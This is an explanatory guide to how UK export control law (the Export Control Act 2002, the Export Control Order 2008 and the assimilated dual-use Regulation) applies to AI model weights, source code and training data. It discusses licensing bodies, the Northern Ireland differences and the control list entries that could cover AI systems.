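# UK export controls on AI model weights, software and training data: what counts as a controlled transfer

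## Which laws govern the export of AI from the UK?

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or information leave a country. In the UK they cover military items and dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses, and they apply to emails and downloads as well as physical shipments. The UK has no separate export law for artificial intelligence, so a company sending a trained model to a customer in Toronto is subject to the same legislation as one shipping machine tools. Either company commits a criminal offence if it exports a controlled item without the right licence.

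The controls depend mainly on where people are, not on their nationality. The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), the government body that runs the licensing system, explains in *Export controls applying to academic research* that the UK does not have "deemed exports", the American term for treating a disclosure to a foreign national inside the country as an export. An engineer in London who gives controlled model files to a Brazilian colleague in the same office ordinarily needs no licence, because the files have not left the UK. If a British colleague opens those files from a hotel in Singapore, that is a transfer to Singapore. ECJU's *Exporting military or dual-use technology* (2021) says this applies even if the employee does not intend to pass the material on. Nationality still matters for some controls connected with weapons of mass destruction (WMD), which apply to UK nationals and UK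 companies abroad.

Foreign origin makes no difference either. A London firm that has brought in controlled technology from a Californian developer needs a UK licence to send it on to Toronto, and ECJU's technology guidance gives US origin as its example of an irrelevant fact. US permission does not replace the UK licence, and the firm may well need both. The Higher Education Export Control Association (HEECA), a UK university body, warns in *US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) Using US-Derived Research Equipment in the UK* (2022) that the US rules cover re-exports of items subject to them, and count some transfers within the importing country as re-exports. A transfer from London to Leeds can therefore need US permission even though it needs no UK licence.

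### The Act, the Order and the Regulation

The *Export Control Act 2002* gives the Secretary of State power to control, by order, the export of goods, the transfer of technology, technical assistance given overseas, and trade in controlled goods. It prohibits very little by itself. The power over technology transfers matters most for AI. It covers transfer by any means, including speech, and treats information contained in software as technology. Ministers may also regulate a transfer between two places outside the UK if a UK person makes or controls it, and a transfer within the UK if there is reason to believe that someone may use the technology abroad.

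The Act limits these powers in two ways. Section 5 allows ministers to impose only controls that give effect to international obligations or fall within categories listed in a schedule to the Act, beginning with military equipment and technology. Section 8 protects the communication of information in the ordinary course of scientific research, the publication of information, and the sharing of information that is already public. Ministers may interfere with these activities only where necessary, and no more than is necessary. But section 8 binds the minister who makes the order, and that minister also judges what is necessary, so an AI laboratory cannot treat it as standing permission to send its work abroad. The two instruments below contain the exemptions an exporter can rely on directly.

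The first is the *Export Control Order 2008* (the Order), the main set of controls made under the Act. In its original form, Article 3 of the Order forbids anyone to export military goods, or to transfer military software or technology electronically, subject to exceptions and licences. The Order uses only part of the power that Parliament granted. Article 2 ordinarily limits "transfer" to cases where the sender or starting point is in the UK and the recipient or destination is abroad, except in Articles 10 and 11, which concern WMD. The Order has four schedules. Schedule 1 lists goods subject to stricter trade controls, Schedule 2 is the military list, Schedule 3 is the UK's own list of dual-use items, and Schedule 4 lists countries, including the embargoed destinations.

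The second instrument, the Regulation, is Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009, an EU law that the UK kept after Brexit, amended, and now calls "assimilated" law. It governs dual-use exports from England, Wales and Scotland. Exporters need an authorisation, in practice a licence, for any item listed in its Annex I. It defines "export" to include sending software or technology out of the UK electronically and making it available in electronic form to people outside the UK. A developer may therefore have to read both instruments for a single model, the Order for military uses and the Regulation for most dual-use ones.

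### What is the control list?

Exporters rarely start from the legislation. They start from the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), a consolidated document that reproduces the schedules and annexes one after another. The parts most relevant to AI are these:

| Part of the control list | Where its legal force comes from | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| UK Military List | Schedule 2 to the Order | Military goods, software and technology, with codes beginning ML |
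| UK Dual-Use List | Schedule 3 to the Order | Dual-use items that the UK controls nationally, with codes beginning PL |
| Dual-Use List | Annex I to the Regulation; in Northern Ireland, the EU's own Annex I | Dual-use items that derive from international agreements |

Other parts deal with firearms, instruments of torture, radioactive sources and the like.

Annex I has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, running from nuclear materials to aerospace. Category 4 covers computers and category 5 covers telecommunications and information security, but there is no category for artificial intelligence. Within each category, a letter marks the kind of item, with D for software and E for technology. For example, 5D002 is the code for information security software. Someone exporting a model rather than a machine will mostly need the D and E entries. Many entries also carry a mark showing which international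 arrangement the control came from, such as [W] for the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use technology.

The government warns at the front of the list that the text it reproduces "has no force in law", and some of that text is out of date. The December 2025 edition reprints an old definition under which Northern Ireland applies Regulation 428/2009, although a footnote a few pages earlier correctly gives the newer EU regulation. The controls themselves also change. In late 2025, according to ECJU's *NTE 2025/29* (2025), the government moved controls on certain emerging technologies from Schedule 3 to Annex I, after the EU had adopted similar controls. *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), reposted by Mr. Sanctions, describes regulations amending Schedule 2, Schedule 4 and Annex I, which ministers laid before Parliament on 3 November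 2026 and which were due to take effect on 1 December. Anyone classifying a model should use the list to find the relevant entries and then check the current legislation.

### Who grants licences, and who enforces the rules?

ECJU handles licence applications, but the Secretary of State makes the legal decision to grant or refuse a licence. ECJU's department, the Department for Business and Trade, became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade in July 2026, but much of ECJU's guidance still uses the old name.

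The main advisers on licence applications are the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office and the Ministry of Defence, which assess each application against the published Strategic Export Licensing Criteria. According to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Foreign Office considers risks such as internal repression, breaches of humanitarian law and diversion to an undesirable user. The Ministry of Defence considers whether anyone could use the export against British or allied forces. The National Cyber Security Centre advises on sensitive communications and computer technology, so it is likely to advise on applications involving AI. The report does not list the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, as an adviser. The institute and AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office under the reorganisation described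 in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), so AI policy and export licensing are now in different departments.

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) enforces the controls and investigates breaches with Border Force, but does not advise on licence applications. Independent prosecutors (the Crown Prosecution Service in England and Wales, and its counterparts in Scotland and Northern Ireland) decide whether to bring a case. Orders made under the *Export Control Act 2002* may create offences carrying up to ten years in prison.

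According to Global Sanctions' *UK issues notice to exporters on exports to sanctioned destinations* (2026), the Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation has, since 27 April 2026, licensed goods that are restricted by sanctions but not by export controls. ECJU still licenses everything subject to export controls, including exports to sanctioned countries.

In 2025 ECJU made 10,921 decisions on standard individual licences, the most common type. It issued 95% of them and refused 501, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026). Equipment and software with an information security function was the largest non-military category, with 1,089 licences, so licensing software is not unusual. Refusals have still been well above their earlier average, which the department attributes partly to the 2022 extension of military end-use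 controls and the inclusion of China in them.

### Why is Northern Ireland different?

Great Britain and Northern Ireland have different dual-use export laws. Great Britain kept an older EU regulation, which the EU has replaced with Regulation (EU) 2021/821. The newer regulation applies in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, the UK–EU agreement on Northern Ireland's trading position after Brexit, which keeps certain EU legislation in force there. The *Export Control Order 2008* defines "the dual-use Regulation" as the assimilated text in Great Britain and the EU text in Northern Ireland.

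The main effect for an AI exporter is on trade with the EU. According to the Northern Ireland business guide *Export controls* (2025), a Belfast firm needs no licence to send controlled dual-use items to Great Britain or an EU country, but needs one to send them anywhere else. If a model's weights fall within Annex I, the firm can therefore send them to Manchester or Dublin without a licence, but not to Boston. The firm's Manchester office would need a licence to send the same weights to Dublin, though it may be able to use a published open general licence for dual-use exports to EU countries.

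The business guide states the rule for EU destinations without exceptions, but ECJU's technology guidance excludes technology in Annex IV, a shorter list of especially sensitive items, and any technology for a WMD end-use outside the EU. ECJU last updated that guidance in March 2021, before the EU adopted Regulation 2021/821, and it cites the old regulation. It is safer to assume that both exceptions still apply. The rule does not cover military software and technology, because Regulation 2021/821 applies only to dual-use items. The Order applies to the whole UK, so sending Schedule 2 technology from Belfast to Dublin counts as a transfer out of the UK.

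The two versions of Annex I can also differ, as they did for a month in 2025. According to ECJU's *NTE 2025/30* (2025), the EU's changes applied in Northern Ireland from 15 November, but the British ones applied only from 16 December. The trade software company AEB reports in *Check your material master* (2026) that the EU published another revision on 19 November 2026, so a Belfast exporter should again check the EU text rather than rely on the British one.

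### Which parts of an AI system can leave the country?

People speak of exporting "a model", but an AI system has several parts, and each can travel without the others.

The architecture specifies how many layers the network has, what each computes and how they connect. Source code implements this design so that a computer can run it, and usually includes separate programs for training and operating the model. The weights are the numbers set during training. They are stored in ordinary files, which are often large. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Someone with the weights and compatible code can run the model on their own machines and train it further without more help from the developer.

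Training data is the material the model learned from, such as text, images, sensor recordings or laboratory results. A recipient who has the data and the training code without the weights could build a similar model, but would have to repeat the computation. Documentation ranges from a user manual to detailed notes on how the developers prepared the data, chose the training settings and fixed problems. Such notes may be worth more to a competent rival than the code. Hosted access differs from these because the weights stay on the provider's computers, and the customer sends inputs and receives outputs over a network.

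A hypothetical company in Bristol has a model that identifies vessels from sonar recordings. A contractor in Warsaw has access to the company's code repository, a partner in Ohio receives the weights, an employee flies to Seoul with the recordings on a laptop, and a customer in Oslo uses the finished model through a website. The legal answer for one of these events does not settle the others, so the company has to classify each part separately and then establish what happened to it.

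### Five questions for any transfer

The legislation does not come with a flow chart, but its provisions fit a fixed order of questions:

1. Is the item software or technology? In rough terms these mean computer programs, and information needed to develop, produce or use something.
2. Does an entry on the control list cover it?
3. Has a transfer abroad occurred, or is one about to occur?
4. Does an exemption apply, for instance because the information is already in the public domain?
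5. Does an end-use control, which depends on the item's intended use or destination, require a licence anyway?

If the answer to the second question is no, the exporter goes straight to the fifth, because end-use controls exist to cover unlisted items. If the answer to the third is no, the exporter can normally stop there, although the WMD controls extend to some transfers within the UK. A yes to the fourth removes only the ordinary list-based requirement. ECJU warns in its guidance for academic researchers that end-use controls can apply even to basic scientific research, which is otherwise exempt.

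That guidance has its own checklist, in a slightly different order. Researchers first ask whether their software or technology is linked to the control list, or whether they know or suspect that the recipient wants it for WMD purposes. Later questions include whether the material is in the public domain and whether the recipient intends to use or send the information "outside the EU". That wording appears to date from when the UK was an EU member, and a developer in Great Britain should not rely on it, because controlled weights also need a licence for export to EU countries.

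## Are model weights, source code and training data "technology" or "software"?

An electronic transfer can breach the list-based controls only if it contains software or technology. The control list usually has separate entries for the two, with different tests, so whether a company needs a licence can depend on the classification. None of the definitions mentions weights or machine learning, so exporters have to fit the parts of an AI system into general wording that predates today's models. Source code and documentation are fairly easy to classify, training data is harder, and weights are the hardest.

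### How does the law define technology?

*The Export Control Order 2008* has a broad definition of "technology" and a narrow one. The broad definition, in Article 2, covers any information "capable of use in connection with" the development, production or use of any goods, including information in software and in documents such as blueprints and manuals. A textbook on metal fatigue would qualify because an engineer could use it to design goods.

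Schedule 2, the military list, defines "technology" narrowly as specific information "necessary for" the development, production or use of goods or software. The textbook would probably not meet this definition, because it is not specific to any product and no particular product depends on it. The heat-treatment recipe for a particular gun barrel would meet it. Schedule 3, the UK's own dual-use list, uses the same wording.

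Article 2 also sets out which definition applies. If a Schedule defines a term, that definition applies for the purposes of that Schedule. The ban on transferring military technology in Article 3 therefore uses the narrow definition, because "military" in the Order means listed in Schedule 2. The ban for Schedule 3 items works in the same way. Article 6, one of the WMD end-use controls, uses the broad definition because it applies to technology that the sender has grounds for suspecting is for WMD purposes, whether or not either Schedule lists it. A dataset too general to count as technology under the military list can still count as technology under Article 6 if the sender suspects that the recipient wants it for a nerve agent programme.

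The Regulation has its own definition of "technology" in Annex I, which covers specific information necessary for the development, production or use of goods, in the form of "technical data" or "technical assistance". Technical assistance includes skills, training and working knowledge, so an experienced engineer's advice can count as technology, just as a document can.

| Text | What technology means | Examples of forms it can take | Where the definition applies |
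|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2 of the Order | Information capable of use in connection with any goods | Information in software, blueprints, manuals, diagrams, designs | WMD end-use controls in the Order |
| Schedule 2 | Specific information necessary for goods or software | Include models, formulae, algorithms and source code | Military technology |
| Schedule 3 | Specific information necessary for goods or software | Include models, formulae and source code, but not algorithms | Dual-use technology on the UK's own list |
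| Annex I | Specific information necessary for goods | Include models, formulae and algorithms, but not source code | Dual-use technology listed under the Regulation |

The wording of the Schedules and Annex I used here is as of 16 December 2025, taken from the UK government's consolidated list. The amendments due on 1 December 2026, in the notice that Mr. Sanctions reposted, may change some of it.

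Annex I's definition of "technology" mentions goods but not software. Read literally, it excludes information useful only for writing a program. But some Annex I entries expressly control technology for software, so an exporter should not treat the omission as an exemption.

### What did adding "algorithms" change?

A technical note in Schedule 2 to the Order gives examples of the forms information may take: "blueprints, plans, diagrams, models, formulae, algorithms, tables, 'source code'", engineering designs, specifications, manuals and instructions. The list is open-ended, so forms it omits can still count as information.

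The word "models" in the definition of technology does not settle whether AI models are covered. It appears beside blueprints and diagrams, where it most naturally means a physical or mathematical representation of a product. Elsewhere in Schedule 2, "test models" are things that engineers build for experiments, and one entry refers to "physical test models". The word also predates the AI systems now in question. According to a footnote in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it was in the American definition of technology by 1996.

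That does not rule out neural networks. UK courts often apply old statutory words to later inventions, and a network that predicts airflow over a wing is a mathematical model in the ordinary sense. But a developer cannot conclude that a chatbot is technology just because engineers call it a model.

*The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), SI 2025/532, added the word "algorithms" to the Schedule 2 note on 20 May 2025. In *NTE 2025/13* (2025), ECJU described the changes to the Schedule as "routine technical updates" agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The notice names several entries and refers to their technical notes, but it does not mention algorithms or AI, so it gives no separate reason for the new word and no indication that ministers were aiming at machine learning.

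By December 2025, the word had also been added to Annex I, the EU list, which applies in Northern Ireland (*Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, 2025). Schedule 3 still lacked the word then, but its examples are also open-ended, so the omission probably makes no practical difference.

The practical effect in Schedule 2 is also small. The May 2025 change rules out the argument that an algorithm, meaning a procedure as distinct from the code that carries it out, is too abstract to count as information. That argument was already weak because the list was open-ended. A company that emails a written description of a new method for training missile-guidance networks is sending information, even if the email contains no code.

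The information must still be specific and necessary, and meet the terms of an entry. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) argued in 2026 that basic machine-learning algorithms will mostly fall outside the controls, even where the finished model is controlled, because they have so many applications that they would rarely count as "required" for a controlled item. For example, the amendment did not extend controls to a standard method for adjusting weights during training, which developers use for tasks as different as translation and weather forecasting.

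The new word also does not settle the status of weights. Weights are the output of a training algorithm rather than an algorithm themselves. A finished network can be described as a very long algorithm with the weights as its constants, but that description covers the weights and the code together.

### Is source code software, technology or both?

Under Article 2 of the Order, software means one or more programmes or microprogrammes (elementary instructions kept in special storage) fixed in a tangible medium, such as a hard disk. A programme is "a sequence of instructions" to carry out a process, in a form that a computer can execute or that can be converted into one. Source code, such as a Python training script, meets this definition because it is a series of instructions that another program converts into something the machine can run.

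But Schedule 2 also lists source code as a form of information. The note defines it as "a convenient expression of one or more processes" that a programming system can turn into executable form. The same script therefore meets both definitions.

The military list deals with this overlap in a note at the end of ML21, its software entry, which directs exporters to ML22, the technology entry, for source code. A defence company sending a customer a targeting program would first check ML21 for the compiled version and ML22 for the source code. The distinction is awkward for AI because developers write much of their code in Python and usually distribute it as source, with no separate compiled version. Much of the code for a military model would therefore fall under the technology entry, although most engineers would call it software.

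For most dual-use items, however, source code fits best as software under Annex I. The Annex's examples of technical data leave out source code, and its definition of "program", like the Order's, includes instructions convertible into executable form. It also defines "object code", the compiled form, separately from source code. Comments and design notes inside the source files may also contain technology.

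### Are weights software?

A weights file looks like data that a program reads, such as a photograph or a spreadsheet, rather than a sequence of instructions. Suppose a very small network scores a vessel by calculating 0.8 × engine noise − 1.2 × speed + 0.3. Its weights file holds the numbers 0.8, −1.2 and 0.3, and separate code tells the computer to multiply and add. A network with 70 billion weights has far more numbers and more complicated code, but the instructions are still separate from the weights.

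However, the split between code and numbers is partly a matter of convenience. A developer could type the three numbers directly into the formula, making them part of a program that everyone would call software. It would be strange if moving them to a separate file took them outside the definition, since the computer does the same calculation either way. The file format may also matter, because some formats hold only labelled arrays of numbers, while others also record the operations that connect them, which comes close to a sequence of instructions.

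A file containing only model weights is probably not software on the ordinary meaning of the words. Relying on that reading alone to send one abroad would be risky, particularly because weights may be technology instead.

### Are weights technology?

Weights are information, and Schedule 2's technical note allows for information stored on disk or tape. None of the definitions requires that a person be able to read the information. The difficult question is whether weights are "specific" and "necessary", and what they are necessary for.

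Model weights could be technology for the model's own software. Schedule 2 defines "use" to include operation, and the code cannot do what its developers trained it to do without the weights. If the complete model is software on the military list, its weights are strong candidates for ML22, which covers technology required for the operation of listed software. Weights could also be technology for a physical product. For example, the weights of an image-recognition network inside a missile's guidance system are necessary for operating that missile.

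A general-purpose language model is a much weaker case. It may be able to explain how guidance systems work, but an engineer does not need those particular weights to build one. The developer also usually could not identify which weights contain the explanation. This makes it hard to describe the file as specific information about guidance systems, even if a skilled user could get useful information from it.

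Commentators lean towards calling weights technology, but not with certainty. The barrister Faizul Azman (2025), in *Owning the Code, Losing Control*, argues that weights are technology because they contain specific information necessary to use a model or reproduce its function, but writes that the question "remains debated". Azman also says that regulators treat weights as embodying technical knowledge when someone uses them for controlled applications, but cites no decision in which they did so.

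This reasoning is incomplete because information needed to reproduce a model's function is controlled only if it relates to something on the control list, as Azman accepts elsewhere in the article. For example, the weights of a model that sorts holiday photographs are necessary for its function, but no entry on the list covers them.

Azman also quotes the narrow definition as if it applied to the whole Order, but it applies only to Schedules 2 and 3. The doubt about "specific information" therefore arises under the military list in Schedule 2 but not under Article 6, which only requires that the information be capable of use in connection with goods. Weights that help a chemist to design production equipment could meet that test even if they are too general for Schedule 2.

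Brockmann is more cautious than Azman, writing in the SIPRI analysis that AI models, algorithms and training data may be either software or technology, and that Wassenaar's examples of technical data could "conceivably include" all three. The current UK text includes the word "algorithms" in those examples, while the version Brockmann quotes does not, so the UK text is clearer about algorithms but no clearer about weights. Brockmann adds that many states are unsure how the controls should apply to AI.

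The United States has not fully answered the question either. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, controlled model weights but did not specify whether models are technology. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown, if the models themselves are the controlled item, this was the first time the department had treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The order did not identify any items for which the models were necessary. American decisions do not bind UK officials, but anyone trying to control a general-purpose model as technology under the UK lists would face the same problem of identifying such items.

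### When does training data count as technology?

All training data is information, but most of it is neither specific to a controlled item nor necessary for one. A scrape of public web pages, for example, might contribute to thousands of models. The hypothetical Bristol company's sonar recordings are more likely to count as "technology", and their status could change as the company works on them.

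Hundreds of hours of unsorted sea noise have many uses, including research on whales. If the company's analysts then pick out the recordings of submarines, label each with the class of vessel, remove background sounds and add artificial variations, the collection has a particular purpose. SIPRI's Brockmann describes this as a growing degree of "intentionality" in the data, as developers structure and label it to give the model certain capabilities. Many arms producers prepare or commission their own datasets, which should make the purpose easier to establish. Looking for intentionality helps less with models that learn from large unlabelled collections.

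The meaning of "necessary" is open to argument, but it makes more sense to read it as necessary for developing this particular product than as irreplaceable. If it meant irreplaceable, hardly any blueprint would qualify, because engineers can usually find another design. On the first reading, the labelled recordings could be technology for developing the Bristol company's software, even if the company could perhaps have trained an equally good model on other recordings. ML22 would then apply if that software is itself on the military list and the data is "required" for it.

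Azman takes a wider view in a hypothetical example. A renewable-energy company assembles decades of research on high-temperature materials and trains a model on it. The model produces designs that could withstand the pressures in a rocket engine. In the example, ECJU advises that the company needs a licence to share both the model and the dataset with partners abroad. The conclusion about the model is plausible if a control entry covers it. The conclusion about the dataset needs more support, because the model's output does not prove that its training data was specific to rocket engines. The company would need to examine what is in the dataset.

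The military list also covers some kinds of data in a separate entry, ML17, which includes "libraries" specially designed or modified for military use with listed systems, equipment or components. Schedule 2 defines a library as a collection of technical information, "reference to which may enhance the performance" of equipment. A database of submarine sounds that a naval sonar consults during operation seems to fit this definition well. Training data less clearly qualifies because the finished model normally doesn't refer to it, though the same collection might be used for both training and reference during operation.

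Article 3 bans the electronic transfer of military "software or technology" and does not mention libraries. An emailed library would probably still fall within the ban, because Schedule 2 lists libraries and they are information within the broad definition in Article 2. This is an interpretation, as the Order does not say so expressly.

Documentation is easier to classify. The examples of information include manuals, instructions and specifications, so the only question is what they contain. Detailed notes on training a submarine classifier could be technology even if the company never sends the recordings or the weights.

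### Are code and weights one item?

Developers often distribute a model as one download containing the weights, the code that runs them and configuration files. The definitions include no rule for a package like this. One approach is to treat it all as software, because ordinary programs also contain material that is not instructions, such as icons, dictionaries and tables of constants, and people do not usually classify these separately.

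The other approach is to classify each file separately. This suits many AI packages, because the code is often a generic open-source program that can run hundreds of models, while the weights make the particular model valuable. Classifying the package as a whole could give too much importance to code that anyone can already download.

The classification matters if a company sends the code and weights separately. Suppose the Bristol company sends its partner in Ohio the code on Monday and the weights on Tuesday, and the complete model is software on the military list. The weights may not be a programme, but the partner needs them to operate listed software, so ML22 could still cover them as technology. The answer is less certain under Annex I, because its definition of technology refers only to goods, and it would depend largely on the particular entry.

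Under Article 2 of the Order, a storage medium that holds military or dual-use software or technology normally counts as military or dual-use goods. A portable drive containing controlled weights is therefore normally controlled as goods, but the company still has to decide whether the weights are software or technology to know whether they are controlled.

Installing software on a computer can have a similar effect. ML21 covers software that enables unlisted equipment to perform the military functions of listed equipment. A note directs exporters of general-purpose computers with such software installed to the entries for military systems, equipment and components. The same program could therefore count as software when the company emails it and as part of a military system when the company ships it installed on a computer.

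### When does the label matter?

The distinction matters most when the list controls only the technology or only the software for an item. For example, PL8001, on the UK's own dual-use list, controls certain equipment for detecting explosives, and the technology required to use it, when the destination is outside a group of countries that includes the EU states, the US and Japan. It has no software entry. It excludes detectors that need an operator's judgement to establish that explosives are present, so the detectors it covers are automatic ones, of the kind that might use AI.

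A company in Leeds that has sold one of these scanners to an airport in Brazil might want to email new weights for it. PL8001 applies if the weights are technology required for using the scanner, but not if they are only software. Nothing in the definitions prevents a file from being both, so the company could not rely on calling the update "software" on the invoice. It would have to show that the weights are software and that they are not also technology.

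More often the list covers both software and technology, and the test depends on which of the two an item is. ML21 generally covers software specially designed or modified for a military purpose, while ML22 covers technology "required" for a listed item. Specialists can mix up the two entries. Azman, for example, places software specially designed for developing rockets and drones under ML22, but the military list puts software in ML21. Since the status of weights is uncertain, a careful exporter would check them against both entries.

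Some exemptions also depend on whether an item is classed as technology or software. In the UK government's list, the definition of "basic scientific research" refers to Annex I's technology notes but not to its software note. Software has a separate exemption for products on general retail sale.

The label makes little difference to the WMD control in Article 6, which applies to goods, software and technology. If the Leeds company had grounds for suspecting that its weights were for a chemical weapons programme, the control would apply whether the weights were software or technology.

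## Which entries on the control list can an AI system meet?

No entry on the UK control list appears to name AI models or weights, either by what a model can do or by how much computing was used to train it. The American rule of January 2025, by contrast, picked out models trained with more than 10^26 operations. ML21 and ML22, the military entries for software and technology, do not mention AI. *NTE 2025/30* sets out 23 new dual-use entries in Annex I, several of which cover chips and computers of the kind AI developers use, but none covers a model. According to the notice that Mr. Sanctions reposted, the latest amendments deal with "advanced computing technologies", but the notice's summary does not mention models or weights. The UK Government's *Notices to exporters*, an index of ECJU's announcements since 2019, includes no title about AI models, though it lists some notices only by number.

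A model therefore comes under the list through its connection with a listed item, such as a torpedo, a virus or a type of transistor. An entry may cover software "specially designed or modified" for that item, or technology "required" for it. The Annex I wording used below predates the December 2026 amendments.

### Are neural networks "neural computers"?

Entry 4A004 in Annex I covers "neural computers", defined as devices that mimic neurons and whose hardware can change the weights and number of connections between their components. A neural network running on ordinary graphics chips falls outside this definition because training changes numbers in the chips' memory, not their circuits. Annex I also lists neural network integrated circuits, which are hardware too.

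Related entries in category 4 cover software and technology for developing or producing a neural computer. A program for designing a neural computer could need a licence, but a language model would not need one just because it runs on such a computer. ECJU's notices on the 2025 and 2026 amendments do not mention removing the neural computer entry.

### When is software "specially designed or modified"?

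Schedule 2 of *The Export Control Order 2008* defines dozens of terms, but not "specially designed". SIPRI reports that some states interpret the phrase more strictly than others. In ordinary English, it refers to what the designers set out to make, not everything the product can do. For example, a mapping app can guide a soldier to a bridge, but its developers did not specially design it for that.

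The words "or modified" cover software that began as a civilian product. This matters more for AI than for most software because developers routinely fine-tune general models, training them further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. It is unclear whether "specially" also qualifies "modified". If it does, a change that just happens to help a military user would not be enough to make the software controlled.

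Under SIPRI's more practical version of the test, software qualifies if, for example, it enables a specific function in a controlled item or allows the item to reach a specific technical parameter. This is a useful indicator but too broad as a definition, because a general-purpose operating system also enables the functions of the equipment it runs on.

### When is technology "required"?

The UK government's list defines "required" technology as "only that portion" that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions. Suppose an entry controls cameras above a certain sensitivity, and a company has a 200-page design file for one. The ten pages describing the noise correction that takes the camera over the threshold are required technology, but the pages about the battery are not.

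The definition adds that required technology "may be shared by different goods", so the camera company's noise correction would not fall outside it just because hospitals use the same correction in scanners. This qualifies SIPRI's argument that basic machine-learning algorithms will mostly fail the test because they have so many applications. A better reason is that developers of controlled and uncontrolled products use the same standard training methods, so those methods do not account for the difference between the products.

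The test is harder to apply where an entry has no performance level, such as ML11, which covers electronic equipment "specially designed or modified for military use". The most sensible reading is that the required technology is whatever gives the equipment its military function, but Schedule 2 does not state this explicitly.

For dual-use items, the General Technology Note at the front of Annex I sets the scope of the technology entries in categories 1 to 9. It has three main rules:

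1. Technology required for the development, production or use of a controlled item is controlled as the relevant entry provides.
2. That technology stays under control even when someone could apply it to an uncontrolled item.
3. The controls do not apply to the minimum technology necessary to install, operate, maintain or repair an item that is uncontrolled, or whose export the government has already authorised.

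The third rule matters for updates. A company licensed to export a controlled drone can normally also send the minimum information the customer needs to fly it. If weights are technology, new weights that fix a faulty navigation system might qualify. Weights that give the drone a controlled function it did not have when ECJU issued the licence would be hard to describe as the minimum. The note does not apply to the military list. The exceptions to ML22 are in Articles 18 and 26 of the Order.

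### Which military entries are most likely to apply?

ML21 covers software in four groups, and an AI system could fall into any of them.

| Part of ML21 | What it covers | An AI system that might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| a | Software specially designed or modified to develop, produce, operate or maintain listed equipment or software, or to develop or produce listed materials | A network that predicts faults in a fighter's engine |
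| b.1 and b.2 | Software specially designed for military use and for simulating weapons systems or military operations | An AI opponent for a staff college's war games |
| b.3 | Software "for determining the effects" of conventional, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | A network that estimates blast damage to buildings |
| b.4 | Software specially designed for military use and for command, communications, control and intelligence | A model that combines battlefield reports for a headquarters |
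| b.5 | Software specially designed or modified for military offensive cyber operations | An agent built to disable an enemy's radar network |
| c | Software that lets unlisted equipment perform the military functions of listed equipment | A model that turns a commercial camera into a weapon sight |
| d | "Other" software specially designed or modified for military use | Almost any other AI made for armed forces |

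The last group is so broad that a developer making a bespoke model for an army will rarely need to argue about whether the others apply. A general office assistant bought by a defence ministry counts as military software only if the supplier specially designed or modified it for military use. It is unclear how much tailoring that requires, but adding a regiment's logo seems too little, while training the model on artillery procedures so that it can plan fire missions would be enough.

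Unlike its neighbours, entry b.3 does not contain the words "specially designed" or "military use". A model that a city council commissions to predict how a nerve agent would spread through its underground railway could therefore meet the entry, even though its purpose is civil defence. A general chatbot that can answer a question about blast radius is less likely to meet it, because the word "for" in the entry suggests that the software's purpose must be to determine weapons' effects.

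ML22 covers technology "required" for the development, production, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of goods or software in Schedule 2. Because it applies to software as well as goods, ML22 can cover the information that developers needed to make an AI model, including source code, training notes and possibly data, once the finished model falls within ML21.

### What about hacking and code-breaking?

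Annex I defines "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protective measures. It must also extract data, modify data, or alter how a program runs so that the device executes someone else's instructions. The list controls intrusion software only indirectly. Entry 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified to generate, command, control or deliver intrusion software, and 4E001 covers technology for developing intrusion software.

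A model fine-tuned to write malware that evades antivirus programs is a strong candidate for 4D004, because it generates intrusion software. A general coding model is not, even if it can write such malware on request, because its developers did not specially design it for that purpose. A model that a security company trains to break into its customers' systems is harder to classify. The customers consent to this to find their own weaknesses, but 4D004 has no general exemption for defensive motives.

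Two narrower carve-outs cover "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response". In Annex I, they apply to the technology controls in 4E001. Schedule 2 has similar carve-outs in ML21.b.5, limited to non-military defensive work. The Schedule defines vulnerability disclosure as identifying a vulnerability, reporting or communicating it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it.

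Suppose a researcher in London uses an AI system to find a flaw in a German manufacturer's router. Emailing the manufacturer an explanation of the flaw and how an attacker could exploit it fits the carve-out. Selling the same explanation to a broker in Dubai does not, because the broker will not repair the router. Sending the manufacturer the model that found the flaw is also hard to call disclosure, because the weights are a tool for finding many vulnerabilities rather than a report of this one.

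Code-breaking has a separate entry, 5A004, which covers equipment designed or modified to defeat cryptographic mechanisms in order to obtain secret information such as passwords, keys or plain text. 5D002 covers software that has the characteristics of that equipment, or performs or simulates its functions. This test depends more on what the software does than the usual "specially designed" test. A network trained to recover encryption keys from a smart card's power consumption would probably meet it. It is less clear whether a general model meets it because it can sometimes break a weak cipher. It probably does not, because 5A004 still describes equipment made for code-breaking, but this argument is weaker here than under 4D004.

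The EU's November 2026 revision added "certain libraries" to the information-security controls, according to AEB. AEB does not explain the term, which may well mean software libraries. A Belfast exporter of security software would need to check the new entry.

### Could a biological design model be covered?

Category 1 of Annex I lists dangerous human, animal and plant pathogens, and toxins. Entry 1E001 covers technology required to develop or produce them, but there is no equivalent software entry for the pathogens. As with the explosives detectors in PL8001, 1E001 can therefore cover the weights of a model that designs viruses only if the weights are technology.

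The weights would still have to be "required" for a listed pathogen. A general model that predicts protein shapes probably fails that test, because it helps with many harmless organisms and is not peculiarly responsible for producing any listed one. The argument that the weights are "required" is much stronger for a model that a laboratory has trained on experiments with one listed virus to predict which mutations will allow the virus to grow in a new cell line.

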